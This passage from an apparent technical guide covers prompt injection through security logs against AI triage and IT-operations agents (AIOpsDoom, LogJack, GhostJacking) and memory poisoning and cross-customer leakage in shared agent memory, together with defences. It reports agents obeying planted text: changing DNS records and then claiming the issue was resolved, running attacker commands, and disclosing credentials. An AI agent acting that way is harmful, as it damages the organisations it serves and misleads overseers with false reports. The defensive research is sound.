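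Servers copy these values exactly because an investigator needs to know what the intruder typed. Errors produce the most attacker-written text because developers log the input that caused a failure. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents AIOpsDoom, an attack tool that exploits this habit by sending malformed requests to every page and form it can find. In one run against a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 log entries containing the planted text. Blocking a request doesn't keep the attacker's text out of the logs if the firewall records the request.

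Pandey and Bhujang point out that one request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. For example, someone probing a website for a database flaw can add a note to the model in the same web address with no extra effort.

Decoys increase a model's exposure to attacker-written text. Some SOCs set up a fake storage folder that no employee has reason to open, so any visit is suspicious. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that if visitors can also write to the folder, an attacker can leave text there and expect a defender's model to read it.

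### Wrong verdicts and wrong actions

Planted text can make a model label an attack harmless or leave it out of a summary. If the model is an agent with tools, the text can also make it take harmful actions, such as opening a firewall port or installing a program.

The attacker's odds differ between these two aims. Suppose the text works on any one occasion with probability *q*. An intruder who sets off *k* alerts has to hide all of them, but an attacker who makes *n* attempts to cause a harmful action needs only one to work:

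$$\Pr(\text{all alerts hidden}) = q^k \qquad \Pr(\text{at least one harmful action}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 50%, an intruder who sets off five alerts hides them all about 3% of the time. If *q* is only 10%, ten attempts cause at least one harmful action about 65% of the time. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. When the same model reads similar text each time, the attempts probably succeed or fail together, so the chance of hiding all five alerts is probably higher than 3% and the chance of at least one harmful action is probably lower than 65%.

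A SOC can remove most of the risk of harmful actions by giving the model read-only tools, but a triage model can still reach wrong verdicts because it has to read the logs.

### Four kinds of planted text on a small model

Pandey and Bhujang measured wrong verdicts by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, invented log entries modelled on two public datasets. The model had no tools and either labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. Each test condition had 80 harmless entries and 120 malicious ones, which covered attacks such as database injection, scanning and the use of stolen passwords. The researchers planted text in one attacker-controlled field of every malicious entry.

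The attacker-written text fell into four classes. A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions. A false-authority message is written as a note from a SOC administrator or team lead. Forged structure imitates the marker that ends a log entry, then adds what looks like a finished verdict. Obfuscated text presents an instruction as if it were encoded data.

They also compared four ways of handling the entries. With no defence, the software listed each field and its value. With labelled fields, it wrapped each value in a named tag and told the model the values were untrusted data. The third added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The fourth used labelled fields without the filter and restricted the answers to a fixed set of labels or pre-written text. The table gives the share of malicious entries on which the two most effective classes succeeded.

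| Task | Planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and phrase filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
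| Response | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct overrides never changed a label and affected at most 15% of summaries. Obfuscated text failed in every condition, which suggests that the model would have recognised nearly all of the attacks without planted text, although the study reports no results for such entries.

Across all four attack classes and three tasks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. Those averages include two classes that rarely worked, which a sensible attacker would not use. For the other two, false authority and forged structure, the average fell from 50.5% to 23.5%.

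Summaries did worst because the model has to decide what matters, what to leave out and how to describe doubt, and planted text can influence each choice. By Pandey and Bhujang's count, none of the undefended summaries corrupted by forged structure gave an explicit "benign" label. The model usually omitted the attack or played it down, so a monitor that searches summaries for the word "benign" would miss most of the damage. However, their one printed example does call the entry benign, so it is unclear how they decided what counted as an explicit label. They also counted more kinds of failure for summaries than for labels, which probably explains part of why summaries did worse.

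Fixed answers keep the attacker's words out of the output, but the model still reads the log, where a fake administrator's note can lead it to choose "benign" from the list. False claims of authority hid more attacks with fixed answers (33%) than with labelled fields alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having fewer options makes the model choose "benign" more often. They did not test fixed answers together with the phrase filter.

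A SOC should not use these percentages to predict its own error rate. They come from one small, older model and synthetic logs, which lack the truncation and formatting quirks of real ones. The model also handled entries one at a time, whereas many SOC products put a whole batch in the context window, where text in one entry might affect how the model reads the others. The attacker never saw the model's answers, so could not use them to improve the wording.

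The researchers also built a simulator based on earlier published results. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but they hid none from GPT-4o-mini. Results from one generation of models may not hold for the next, so a SOC needs to test the model it uses.

### Tests on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested the actions of eight larger models, instead of their verdicts, in April 2026. The models acted as agents diagnosing faults from cloud logs and could issue commands, which Shah's software intercepted before they ran. Shah planted 32 malicious texts in realistic logs and tried each five times per model. Shah also tried ten harmless logs five times each to measure how often the models issued dangerous commands without an attack.

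| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
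| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the exact planted command, but it issued another dangerous command in 19.4% of attempts and never did so when the logs were harmless. It had detected the planted text in 72% of attempts, so recognising an attack did not reliably prevent it from influencing the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest. Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching and did not validate the method, so the second and third columns are less certain than the first.

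Attacks that resembled routine operations worked better than obvious ones. In five attempts with each text, GPT-4o always resisted one with a blatant override marker and always obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure. Commercial filters also missed attacks placed inside logs. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 texts and Google's Model Armor detected none, although both recognised the same texts without the surrounding log format.

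When Shah told the models to report their findings and not carry out fixes, seven of the eight issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of attempts, but Llama still issued it in 30%. The instruction is easy to add, but an agent without the tools to make changes can't make them even if it doesn't follow the instruction.

Shah did not measure verdicts, so Sonnet's 0% does not show that it would also resist false authority in triage. The result covers only a fixed list of texts, while *PIPETTE* (2026) describes attackers who use a second model to rewrite the text over hundreds of attempts. This often works better than choosing from a set list of rewriting rules.

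### False explanations for real errors

Pasquini and colleagues attacked agents for IT operations (AIOps), which use models to find the cause of a fault and propose or apply a repair. Their planted text gives the agent a plausible but false cause for the errors in the log, followed by a repair that weakens the system, rather than telling it to abandon its task.

The attacker explores the target's public pages and identifies the software it runs. They then write an explanation for the errors they plan to cause, tailored to that software, and put it into many malformed requests. The requests fill the log with both the errors and the explanation. In the main experiment, more than 100 errors within a minute raised an alert, which activated the agent. The agent searched the logs, found an explanation that matched the errors and recommended the attacker's repair. The repairs included installing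 software from the attacker's source and returning to a version with a known security flaw.

The researchers ran 180 trials with three test applications, two agent designs and two models. In about 90% of them, the agent recommended the attacker's repair. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Another model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

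Ten conventional prompt injections all failed, though each was tried three times in the configuration that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of those runs. Of the detectors trained on such injections, two missed every false explanation and another caught 15%. A SOC that tests only with injections such as "ignore your instructions" could therefore wrongly conclude that its system is safe.

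A human reviewer may not catch the problem either. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software and added it to the attacker's explanation. The final recommendation was more convincing because it contained correct internal details that the attacker had never supplied.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that the attack would transfer to SOCs, which process similar data in similar ways, but they did not test this. At the clinic, an attacker could enter text in the username box that blames the failed logins on an expired password in a scheduled job, a common cause of real login failures. The explanation would then appear beside the errors the model was analysing.

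### GhostJacking

In August 2026 the security start-up Tenet demonstrated attacks of this kind, which it called GhostJacking, on three commercial platforms at the DEF CON hacking conference. The agents connected to the platforms through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools.

The Cloudflare demonstration is closest to SOC work. The attacker plants text in the user-agent field of a request that Cloudflare's web firewall is certain to block. The firewall logs the request word for word, and an analyst later asks an AI agent to review blocked events. "Every request had already been blocked," Tenet said in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the planted text was made to look like a security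 scanner's finding about the company's DNS records. The agent "fixed" the finding by changing the records, which redirected the company's web and email traffic to the attacker, and then reported the issue as resolved.

The attacks on Datadog, which collects logs, and Sentry, which collects software errors, used false error reports and did not need a blocked request. Both companies issue keys that let a customer's website send its own error reports, and many of these keys are visible in the website's code. An attacker can copy one and submit a false report. In the Datadog demonstration, an engineer asked an agent to check for errors, and the agent ran the attacker's command and disclosed cloud credentials. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read the false report and presented the report's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A separate coding agent acted on that conclusion and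 ran the attacker's program.

The Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6. The same model never issued a planted command in Shah's test. But Shah counted only exact matches with the planted command, while Tenet counted a changed DNS record as a success. Tenet also designed its text for one task and set of tools. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI agent attack another and use the wording of each refusal to improve the next attempt. A model's score on a fixed test therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can practise on the same model.

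News reports give very different estimates of how many organisations are exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That figure seems to be based on market share, because the article also says that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company using either product is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can act on them. Tenet identified at least 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, with a potentially susceptible connection between an agent and Cloudflare. It also found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry keys, but an exposed key means only that an outsider could submit a false report. The 48 organisations are the best available minimum for the Cloudflare attack, and there is no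 comparable figure for the Datadog and Sentry attacks. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all the reported attacks were laboratory tests.

Tenet reported the attacks to the three companies in June. It told SC Media that everything fixable was fixed before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledge the underlying pattern "cannot be closed at their end". Callahan writes in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause, while HEAL Security reports that Sentry acknowledged the issue and introduced a content filter. Both accounts can be true, because a filter blocks particular wording but leaves the public keys in use. The coverage gives only Tenet's summary of Cloudflare's and Datadog's positions.

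The platforms have a reasonable case, because a firewall log without the blocked request would be much less useful to investigators, and neither Cloudflare nor Datadog decides what a customer's agent may do with what it reads. The customer therefore has to control both what the agent reads and what it does. Tenet's advice mostly limits actions, for example by requiring a person to approve each command. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) also limits actions, using a closed list of permitted responses. The SOC can also change what the model reads.

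### Replacing attacker-written values

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes attacker-written text without judging whether it is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack tool on their own application with a harmless canary in place of the planted text. An outsider can write to any log field where the canary appears. For each type of log entry, a model then drafts a template that separates these fields from the parts the application generates. Software checks each template against several examples, and the researchers recommend that a person check it too.

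When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield matches each entry to a template and replaces the untrusted values with consistent pseudonyms such as "User#12". Human investigators can still read the original log. A SOC that already uses such pseudonyms to protect confidential data can extend them to every attacker-written field.

With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded on the three test applications. The applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. To measure the defence's effect on performance, the researchers gave an agent 12 fault-finding tasks three times each. It completed 18 of the 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. The tasks covered only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a misconfigured network port, and neither was an attack.

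AIOpsShield can miss a field that the defender's test did not reach or an entry too irregular for a template. New software versions can add fields, so the defender has to repeat the test after updates. AIOpsShield also does not protect against malicious tools or other poisoned sources, such as the threat reports a SOC retrieves.

These tests did not cover a further problem in SOCs, where text from outside users is often the evidence. AIOpsShield relies on the assumption that such text rarely helps to explain a fault. If an attacker puts a database attack in a web address, replacing the address with "URL#16" also hides the attack from the model. The SOC can avoid this by first running its ordinary detection rules on the original value. The model then receives "URL#16, matched the database-injection rule, 412 characters", which contains the important fact and none of the attacker's words. This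 works only for attacks that match a rule, so an analyst still needs to examine unusual values that do not.

### A procedure for the clinic's logs

The SOC should first record where each value came from. Manivannan and Alharthi propose dividing every log entry into fields that the provider's systems generate and fields that the visitor supplies, and using only the generated fields to group related events. Their prototype groups events this way but does not yet protect the model from the visitor's text, which they say it must do before production use.

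For a login alert at the clinic, the division could look like this:

| Field | Who determines the value | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Time and result of the login | The server | The value |
| Sender's internet address | The network, though an attacker can choose where to connect from | The value, with its owner and country |
| Username | The visitor | A pseudonym if the account exists; otherwise "unknown account" and the length |
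| User agent | The visitor | A category from a fixed list, such as "common browser" or "unrecognised" |
| Web address requested | The visitor | The names of any detection rules it matched, and the length |
| Name of the alert | The SIEM | The value |

The software should then leave out any field that the task does not need. The model can assess a burst of failed logins without the user agent, and text planted in an omitted field never reaches the model. Leaving fields out also reduces the data the SOC sends to an outside provider.

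Some tasks need the original text. If an analyst asks the model to explain an unfamiliar command, for example, a label cannot replace the command. The software should then escape the text, which means converting characters with a special meaning, such as those that close a tag, into harmless equivalents. Escaping makes it harder for an attacker to fake the end of a log entry, but it does not affect false claims of authority or false explanations, which use ordinary words. Pasquini and colleagues found that an attack can survive such changes. One of their applications recorded only web addresses, whose standard encoding garbled the planted text, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

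Shortening the text limits how much of an attacker's message reaches the model. If the clinic's longest username has 18 characters, the software can cut any longer entry to 18 and record the original length. An attacker could still spread a message over 48 short usernames by making 48 login attempts, so replacing usernames with pseudonyms is safer wherever the model doesn't need the original text. If the text must stay, the software should label it as untrusted data, and the SOC should use a model without tools for that task.

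Anything a model writes about untrusted text also has to be labelled untrusted. Seer's summary was dangerous because the coding agent treated it as Sentry's own finding. A summary that draws on a visitor's text should keep the label when it is passed to another model, and also when the SOC saves it, since planted instructions can persist in stored notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent's records hold identifiers and pointers to the original data instead of full copies, mainly because of cost. For a SOC, this also means fewer copies of the attacker's text.

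Finally, the SOC should accept a "benign" verdict only if the model cites evidence for it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend this but did not test it. The evidence should come from fields that the visitor can't write. Otherwise, the model could cite the attacker's explanation. For the clinic's alert, the evidence would be the result of a search for successful logins from that address. The search would find one, so the alert would go to an analyst whatever the usernames contained.

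Software has to check each citation, because a model may invent one. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that a model with ten fields to fill and evidence for six will produce ten plausible answers. The check should confirm that the cited record exists, belongs to the right customer and contains the value the model reports.

This rule will send some harmless alerts to analysts. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), eleven models investigated simulated intrusions and had to cite the log records behind their findings. On average, they retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could prove, but their citations supported only 25.0%. The benchmark did not test "benign" verdicts, but models would probably omit evidence they had found there too. The extra reviews take a few minutes each, but wrongly closing an alert can leave an intruder in the network.

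Summaries need a different arrangement because they have no single verdict to check. Cloudflare (2026) describes AI agents in its managed security service for which ordinary software collects the evidence in a fixed way and the model interprets it. The managed SOC can divide the work on its incident reports in the same way. Software fills in the times, the number of accounts tried, whether any login succeeded and which rules fired, and the model adds an explanation but cannot alter those entries. Planted text could still distort the explanation, but the clinic's report would show the successful login.

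## Keeping incidents, analysts and customers apart in memory

When an analyst closes the clinic's case, the model's context window is cleared, but the SOC keeps much of what was in it. The software saves the conversation so the next shift can continue it, attaches a summary to the ticket, and adds the ticket to a search index. The agent may also keep notes on the clinic's network and save the log query that found the successful login.

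This material is reused in different ways. A conversation comes back when someone reopens it, and a summary comes back when it matches a search. Many agents load their notes at the start of every session. A saved query or script can run again even when the reasons for it are not in the model's context.

Commercial products separate memories mainly by user. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to a user's account. Mem0, a memory service that developers build into their own agents, stores all memories in the same databases and filters each search by user, agent, session and application. In a managed SOC, one analyst may work for the clinic, a law firm and a dozen other customers in a single shift. Tying memory to the analyst's account would mix information from all these customers, so the SOC has to tie it to the customer instead.

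A SOC also needs to separate some incidents within one customer. Suppose the SOC is investigating a clinic administrator for copying patient records, and the administrator asks the SOC's assistant about a slow server. The answer must not mention the investigation. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* describes a test that divided one user's memories by topic. Fixed topics reduced leakage between unrelated subjects in six of seven models, and topics chosen to fit the memories reduced it in all seven. The method only rearranged the memories, so a confidential investigation still needs a separate store that the ordinary assistant can't search.

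### Disclosure, misapplied rules and planted content

The most obvious failure is disclosure, such as a report for a clinic that names a law firm's server. A rule that is valid for one customer can also produce a wrong verdict for another, even when no data is disclosed. And an attacker can plant text that the system stores and later acts on.

A rule saved for one customer can be misapplied to another. Suppose the model mistakes the clinic's nightly backups for data theft, as one manager's model did, and an analyst saves the note "Large nightly transfers are backups." That is true at the clinic, and the false alarms stop. However, the SOC keeps notes for all 40 customers in one store. Two months later, an intruder at the law firm copies 80 GB of client files to an outside server at two in the morning. The search finds the note because it closely matches the alert, and the model suggests closing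 the alert.

A filter for leaked names or passwords would miss the problem, because the note contains neither. The analyst's mistake was to leave out the conditions. A safer note would record that the clinic's backup server sends up to 60 GB to a named storage company between 1 and 3 a.m. It would also include who confirmed this and when the note expires. The short version could hide a theft at the clinic even if the note never left the clinic's store.

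An agent can also make a claim sound more certain when saving it to memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites experiments by Mao and colleagues in which agents sometimes recorded a claim more confidently than the user had stated it. An agent could similarly save an analyst's "probably backups" as "backups".

### Contamination without an attacker

In *No Attacker Needed* (April 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues measured how often one user's harmless convention causes errors for another user. They tested two systems in which a single GPT-4o agent serves several users. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and retrieves earlier questions and their code as examples. They ran it on the MIMIC-III and eICU datasets. MURMUR simulates a Slack workplace where the agent sees the history of everyone's requests.

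The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the user who introduced them but would be wrong for others. They paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention, then ran each task three times with the convention in the shared state.

The conventions caused three types of contamination. Semantic contamination changes what a term means, for example when the agent takes "last year" to mean the past 12 months instead of the calendar year. Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes data, for example by rounding costs that should stay exact. Procedural contamination changes the method, for example by counting each patient once when the question asks for every occurrence. The backup note is semantic contamination because it changes what a large transfer means.

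The researchers also tested cleaning at write time, in which a model rewrites each interaction before the system saves it. The model removes conventions that apply only to that user, and if it can't separate them from the rest, it saves nothing. The table gives the share of runs that the convention made worse.

| Shared state | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital questions and code, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
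| Hospital questions and code, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well on conversations because the convention existed only as text. In EHRAgent, cleaning removed the description of a convention but left the code that implemented it. Some conventions, such as rounding, occupy a single line that a better cleaner might find. Procedural conventions affect the whole program, and cleaning reduced that type of contamination only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU.

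A SOC would have the same problem with saved queries. If a query skips transfers between one and three in the morning, it will still skip them after an analyst deletes the backup note. Yang and colleagues suggest generating new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing old code. A SOC can also require queries to look up values such as backup hours in the current customer's settings.

Many of the resulting errors were hard to notice. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU and 59% on MIMIC-III were wrong answers, and in the rest the agent gave no answer. In a SOC, a wrong answer could mean that the agent confidently labels a real attack "benign".

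In these tests, GPT-4o, now an old model, usually failed to recognise that a stored convention belonged to someone else. The rates don't measure how often contamination happens in daily work, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose tasks that resembled them. No comparable test exists for SOC tasks, but a pooled store of analysts' notes would create the same conditions.

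### Leaks through pooled search and shared memory

Searching a shared memory store is a common cause of disclosure, as the memory survey's example of leaks between users showed. That example, *MemLeak* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2026), studied invented users and found that any one of three measures could block the leaks: dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking each result's owner before the model received it.

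*Whose Credential Is It?* measures how often a search of a shared memory store returns another user's data. The researchers put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store as notes and retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the results included another user's login. This share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 combinations of note style, search method and number of results. Only dividing the store by user removed the exposure.

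The agents rarely used these logins. With ordinary notes, a DeepSeek model acted in another user's account in at most three of 60 runs. But when the researchers replaced the user's login with someone else's and presented it as the user's record, seven models used it in 80–94% of runs. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using the wrong account. A SOC agent that stores firewall logins could complete its task on the wrong customer's firewall, and a test that checks only whether the task succeeded might not detect the error.

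Commercial products have had faults of this kind. In June 2025 Asana, which sells work-management software, told customers that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed some of their data to MCP users at other organisations. Asana took the server offline while it fixed the bug.

Software without bugs can also leak information when the model decides what to share. For *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 workplace scenarios in which cooperative users share a system of agents. They labelled each fact with whether the task needed it and which users were allowed to know it. In one experiment, where each user had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, they compared agents without memory to agents that each had a private store and access to a shared one.

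With memory, the agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user also rose, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. A fact counted if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

The model mostly included what looked relevant. When a single agent worked alone, it included only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to useful facts. If an address that attacked the law firm now attacks the clinic, the law firm's case looks highly relevant, so a SOC shouldn't rely on the model to leave it out.

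### Content planted to act later

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* tested its two-stage attack, in which a later request activates planted text. The tests covered 1,896 cases on seven models, including baselines in which the text could take effect at once. The planted text contained a hidden instruction, an instruction that first made the agent ask the user for missing details, or false information.

Gemini 3 Flash did what the attacker wanted in more than half of the cases with each of these strategies. Across all seven models, false information was the most dangerous strategy overall, and filters that look for commands miss it. Most of the tests used simulated tools, but the researchers also reproduced the attack in OpenCode, an agent framework in real use, with working files and databases.

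As with poisoned documents, planted memories work only if the system retrieves them. The memory survey lists InjecMEM, an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent. It succeeded 76.6% of the time when the system retrieved the planted memory but 35.6% overall, which implies that the system retrieved it in a little under half of the attempts. SOC alerts are repetitive, so the system may retrieve a planted note about failed logins more often.

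Attackers may not need access to the memory store, since MINJA, another attack in the survey, plants records through ordinary questions to the agent. If the managed SOC offers its customers a chat assistant with a shared memory, anyone with a stolen account at one customer could try to influence verdicts at the other 39. A separate memory for each customer would confine the planted text to the customer where it arrived, although it could still do harm there.

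### One search across two customers

The analyst is still investigating the address used to break into the clinic's account, and asks the model whether the SOC has seen it before. The software searches a pooled index of every customer's cases and finds the five nearest matches, three tickets from the clinic and two from the law firm. One of the law firm's tickets describes how someone used the same address to get into a partner's mailbox in March.

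The software copies all five tickets into the context window. The model writes that someone used the address to break into a partner's mailbox at the law firm, and the analyst accepts this sentence for the clinic's incident report. The clinic now knows about a breach that the law firm may not have disclosed to its own clients.

A check on the analyst's permissions wouldn't have helped, because the analyst works for both customers and may read all five tickets. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule based on everyone who will see the conversation. A stored fact *F* may enter conversation *C* only if

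$$V(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F)$$

where *V*(*C*) is the set of current viewers and Aud(*F*) is the set of people who were present when the system recorded the fact. In the SOC, the viewers should include the readers of any report that the conversation will produce. The audience for the law firm's ticket is the SOC and the law firm. The clinic will read the report and isn't in that audience, so the software withholds the ticket before the model runs.

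The rule would allow both customers' tickets in a conversation that only SOC staff will see. Any summary of that conversation needs a narrower audience than either ticket, because neither customer may read about the other. Similarly, Liu's system shows summaries that combine facts from several audiences only to the system's owner.

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios and found no forbidden facts in the context window. The system fell back to public information in all 16 scenarios that required it, such as when it couldn't tell who was present. Forbidden facts stayed out by design, because software applies the rule independently of the model. The rule fails if the viewer list is wrong, so a ticket filed under the wrong customer would still leak.

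### Filtering before or after the search

The SOC can enforce the boundary at several points, and the choice also affects the quality of the results.

| Method | What the clinic's search returns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search everything, then remove other customers' records | Three records in this example, sometimes none | An empty result looks like "never seen" |
| Apply the customer filter inside the search | The clinic's five best matches | A programmer omits the filter from one search path |
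| Keep a separate index for each customer | The clinic's five best matches | The software opens the wrong index |

Filtering after the search protects confidentiality if it happens before the text enters the context window, but it can discard most of the results. If the clinic owns a share *s* of all records and the ranking is unrelated to ownership, the chance that the top *k* results include none of its records is

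$$(1-s)^k$$

With 40 customers of equal size and five results, the chance that none of the results belongs to the clinic is 0.975⁵, or 88%. The software would have to fetch 200 records to get five from the clinic on average. Real searches do better when the question mentions the clinic's own servers, but an outside address or a common type of attack could match any customer. The model might then report that the clinic has never seen the address, because the clinic's earlier ticket ranked sixth and was not fetched.

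Filtering inside the search avoids this. Liu's system does it for summarised memories, so permitted facts fill the context window without gaps. For direct lookups, it returns the same "not found" message whether a record doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Otherwise, a customer could compare the messages and learn that the SOC holds a case on a particular address.

A shared index can be slower for each customer, or miss matches, because its records are not organised by customer. *Curator* (2024) describes an index that builds a compact search tree for each tenant inside a shared one. This index matched the search efficiency of separate indexes while using as little memory as a shared index with filters. *RedMem-Store* (2026), whose own system stores memories for 400 million users, reports that both separate and shared collections work well at moderate numbers of users. A SOC with 40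 customers is far below the scale of that system, and a customer with a few thousand tickets needs no elaborate index, because software can compare the question with every ticket.

Separate indexes also protect better against programming mistakes. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that the product AgentMemory failed to keep users apart, and a later bug report identified a search path that omitted a filter. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in a memory service that divides each account's agents into groups. When an agent requested a memory by identifier, the service checked the account but not the group or the agent's trust level, so a low-trust agent could read another group's record. The developers fixed this on May 31, 2026, and the forbidden request then failed in all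 36 repeat tests.

If the managed SOC had one account with that service and a group for each customer, the gap would have been between two customers, the clinic and the law firm. If each customer has a separate index with its own password, a forgotten filter exposes only the current customer's records. As with adapters, the SOC's software should choose the index based on the customer account on the alert. It should also look up addresses by exact match, because a similarity search can return tickets about a different address with nearly the same digits.

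### Comparing the controls

Separate indexes don't protect customers from bad notes in their own stores, so the SOC needs other controls as well.

| Control | Disclosure to another customer | Misapplied rule | Planted content | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership labels | Text has already reached the model | Less likely | Easier to trace | A wrong label |
| Authorisation before text enters the context window | Blocked | Blocked between customers | Confined to one customer | A ticket filed under the wrong customer |
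| Expiry | Limited to recent records | Outdated rules disappear | Must trigger before the deadline | Copies and related text remain |
| Review of writes | Some secrets removed | Missing conditions noticed | Some caught | Staff time; rules inside scripts |
| Erased sessions | Little left to disclose | No rule carried over | Little left to trigger | Useful history lost; stray copies |

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, naming the owner in each stored login reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one. An ownership tag at the end of the line helped only some models. Misuse largely returned when the label named the wrong person, so the SOC's software should take the customer's name from the ticket instead of asking the model to write it. The labels also led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when its memories were correct.

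*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that labels each piece of memory with its scope, origin and authority as well as its owner. The software checks these labels when text enters the context window, when the system saves or reloads that text, and when the text leads to a tool call. Text from a web page can't give itself the authority of a user's instruction. In a SOC, this would prevent a username from becoming a trusted instruction merely because an agent copied it into a note.

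**Expiry.** The backup note should expire when the clinic might have changed its backups, perhaps after three months, so that an analyst can confirm or delete it. Deleting a note about a server may not remove the information, because the SOC may still have tickets that imply it. In *MemLeak* (a different study from Mudgal's), Wang and Zhang (2026) told systems to forget facts about invented people. In systems that delete entries, direct questions recovered fewer than 1% of the facts, but related text that the systems had kept revealed 18.3%.

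Deleting a source removes less memory when each summary covers less of the conversation. The memory survey describes a system by Ameur and colleagues in which deleting a source also makes every summary based on it unreadable. Deleting 1% of the conversation removed 73.0% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four turns. The managed SOC should therefore summarise each incident separately and never combine data from different customers in one summary.

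**Review of writes.** In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pass on summaries of hostile conversations. The summaries passed a toxicity detector but still made later agents more hostile. Cleaning the conversation before summarising it greatly reduced this effect, while cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place. The experiment tested tone, not security verdicts, but an attacker's false explanation could also survive in a summary after a filter has removed every suspicious phrase. This is another reason to remove or label attacker-written text before the model summarises the case.

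A person can review the notes that make the model treat something as harmless, even though reviewing every saved sentence isn't possible. The reviewer should reject any such note that doesn't specify the customer, the systems involved and an end date, and should check saved queries for the same details.

**Erased sessions.** *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that destroys each conversation after use. Erasure succeeded 76.75% of the time on average over 72 tests, which included cache and server failures. The system also gave each department its own model instance and store, and a separate set of 55 attack tests on this isolation found a 92% defence rate. The remaining risks came from logging systems and badly configured credentials. These are small tests of one design, but they show that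 an erased session can leave copies in places the conversation software doesn't control. Shared model servers can also leak data through their caches, which needs separate defences.

A SOC can't erase most of its work, because investigations last for weeks and may end in court. Erasure suits one-off tasks, such as explaining a command, where the analyst copies the useful part of the answer into the ticket and doesn't need the rest.

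The managed SOC should start with separate stores and an authorisation check for every route into the context window, because these controls don't depend on the model's judgement. It should then review the notes that make alerts less urgent and give each note an expiry date. Labels are a useful backup for mistakes that get past the stores.

### What a managed SOC can share across customers

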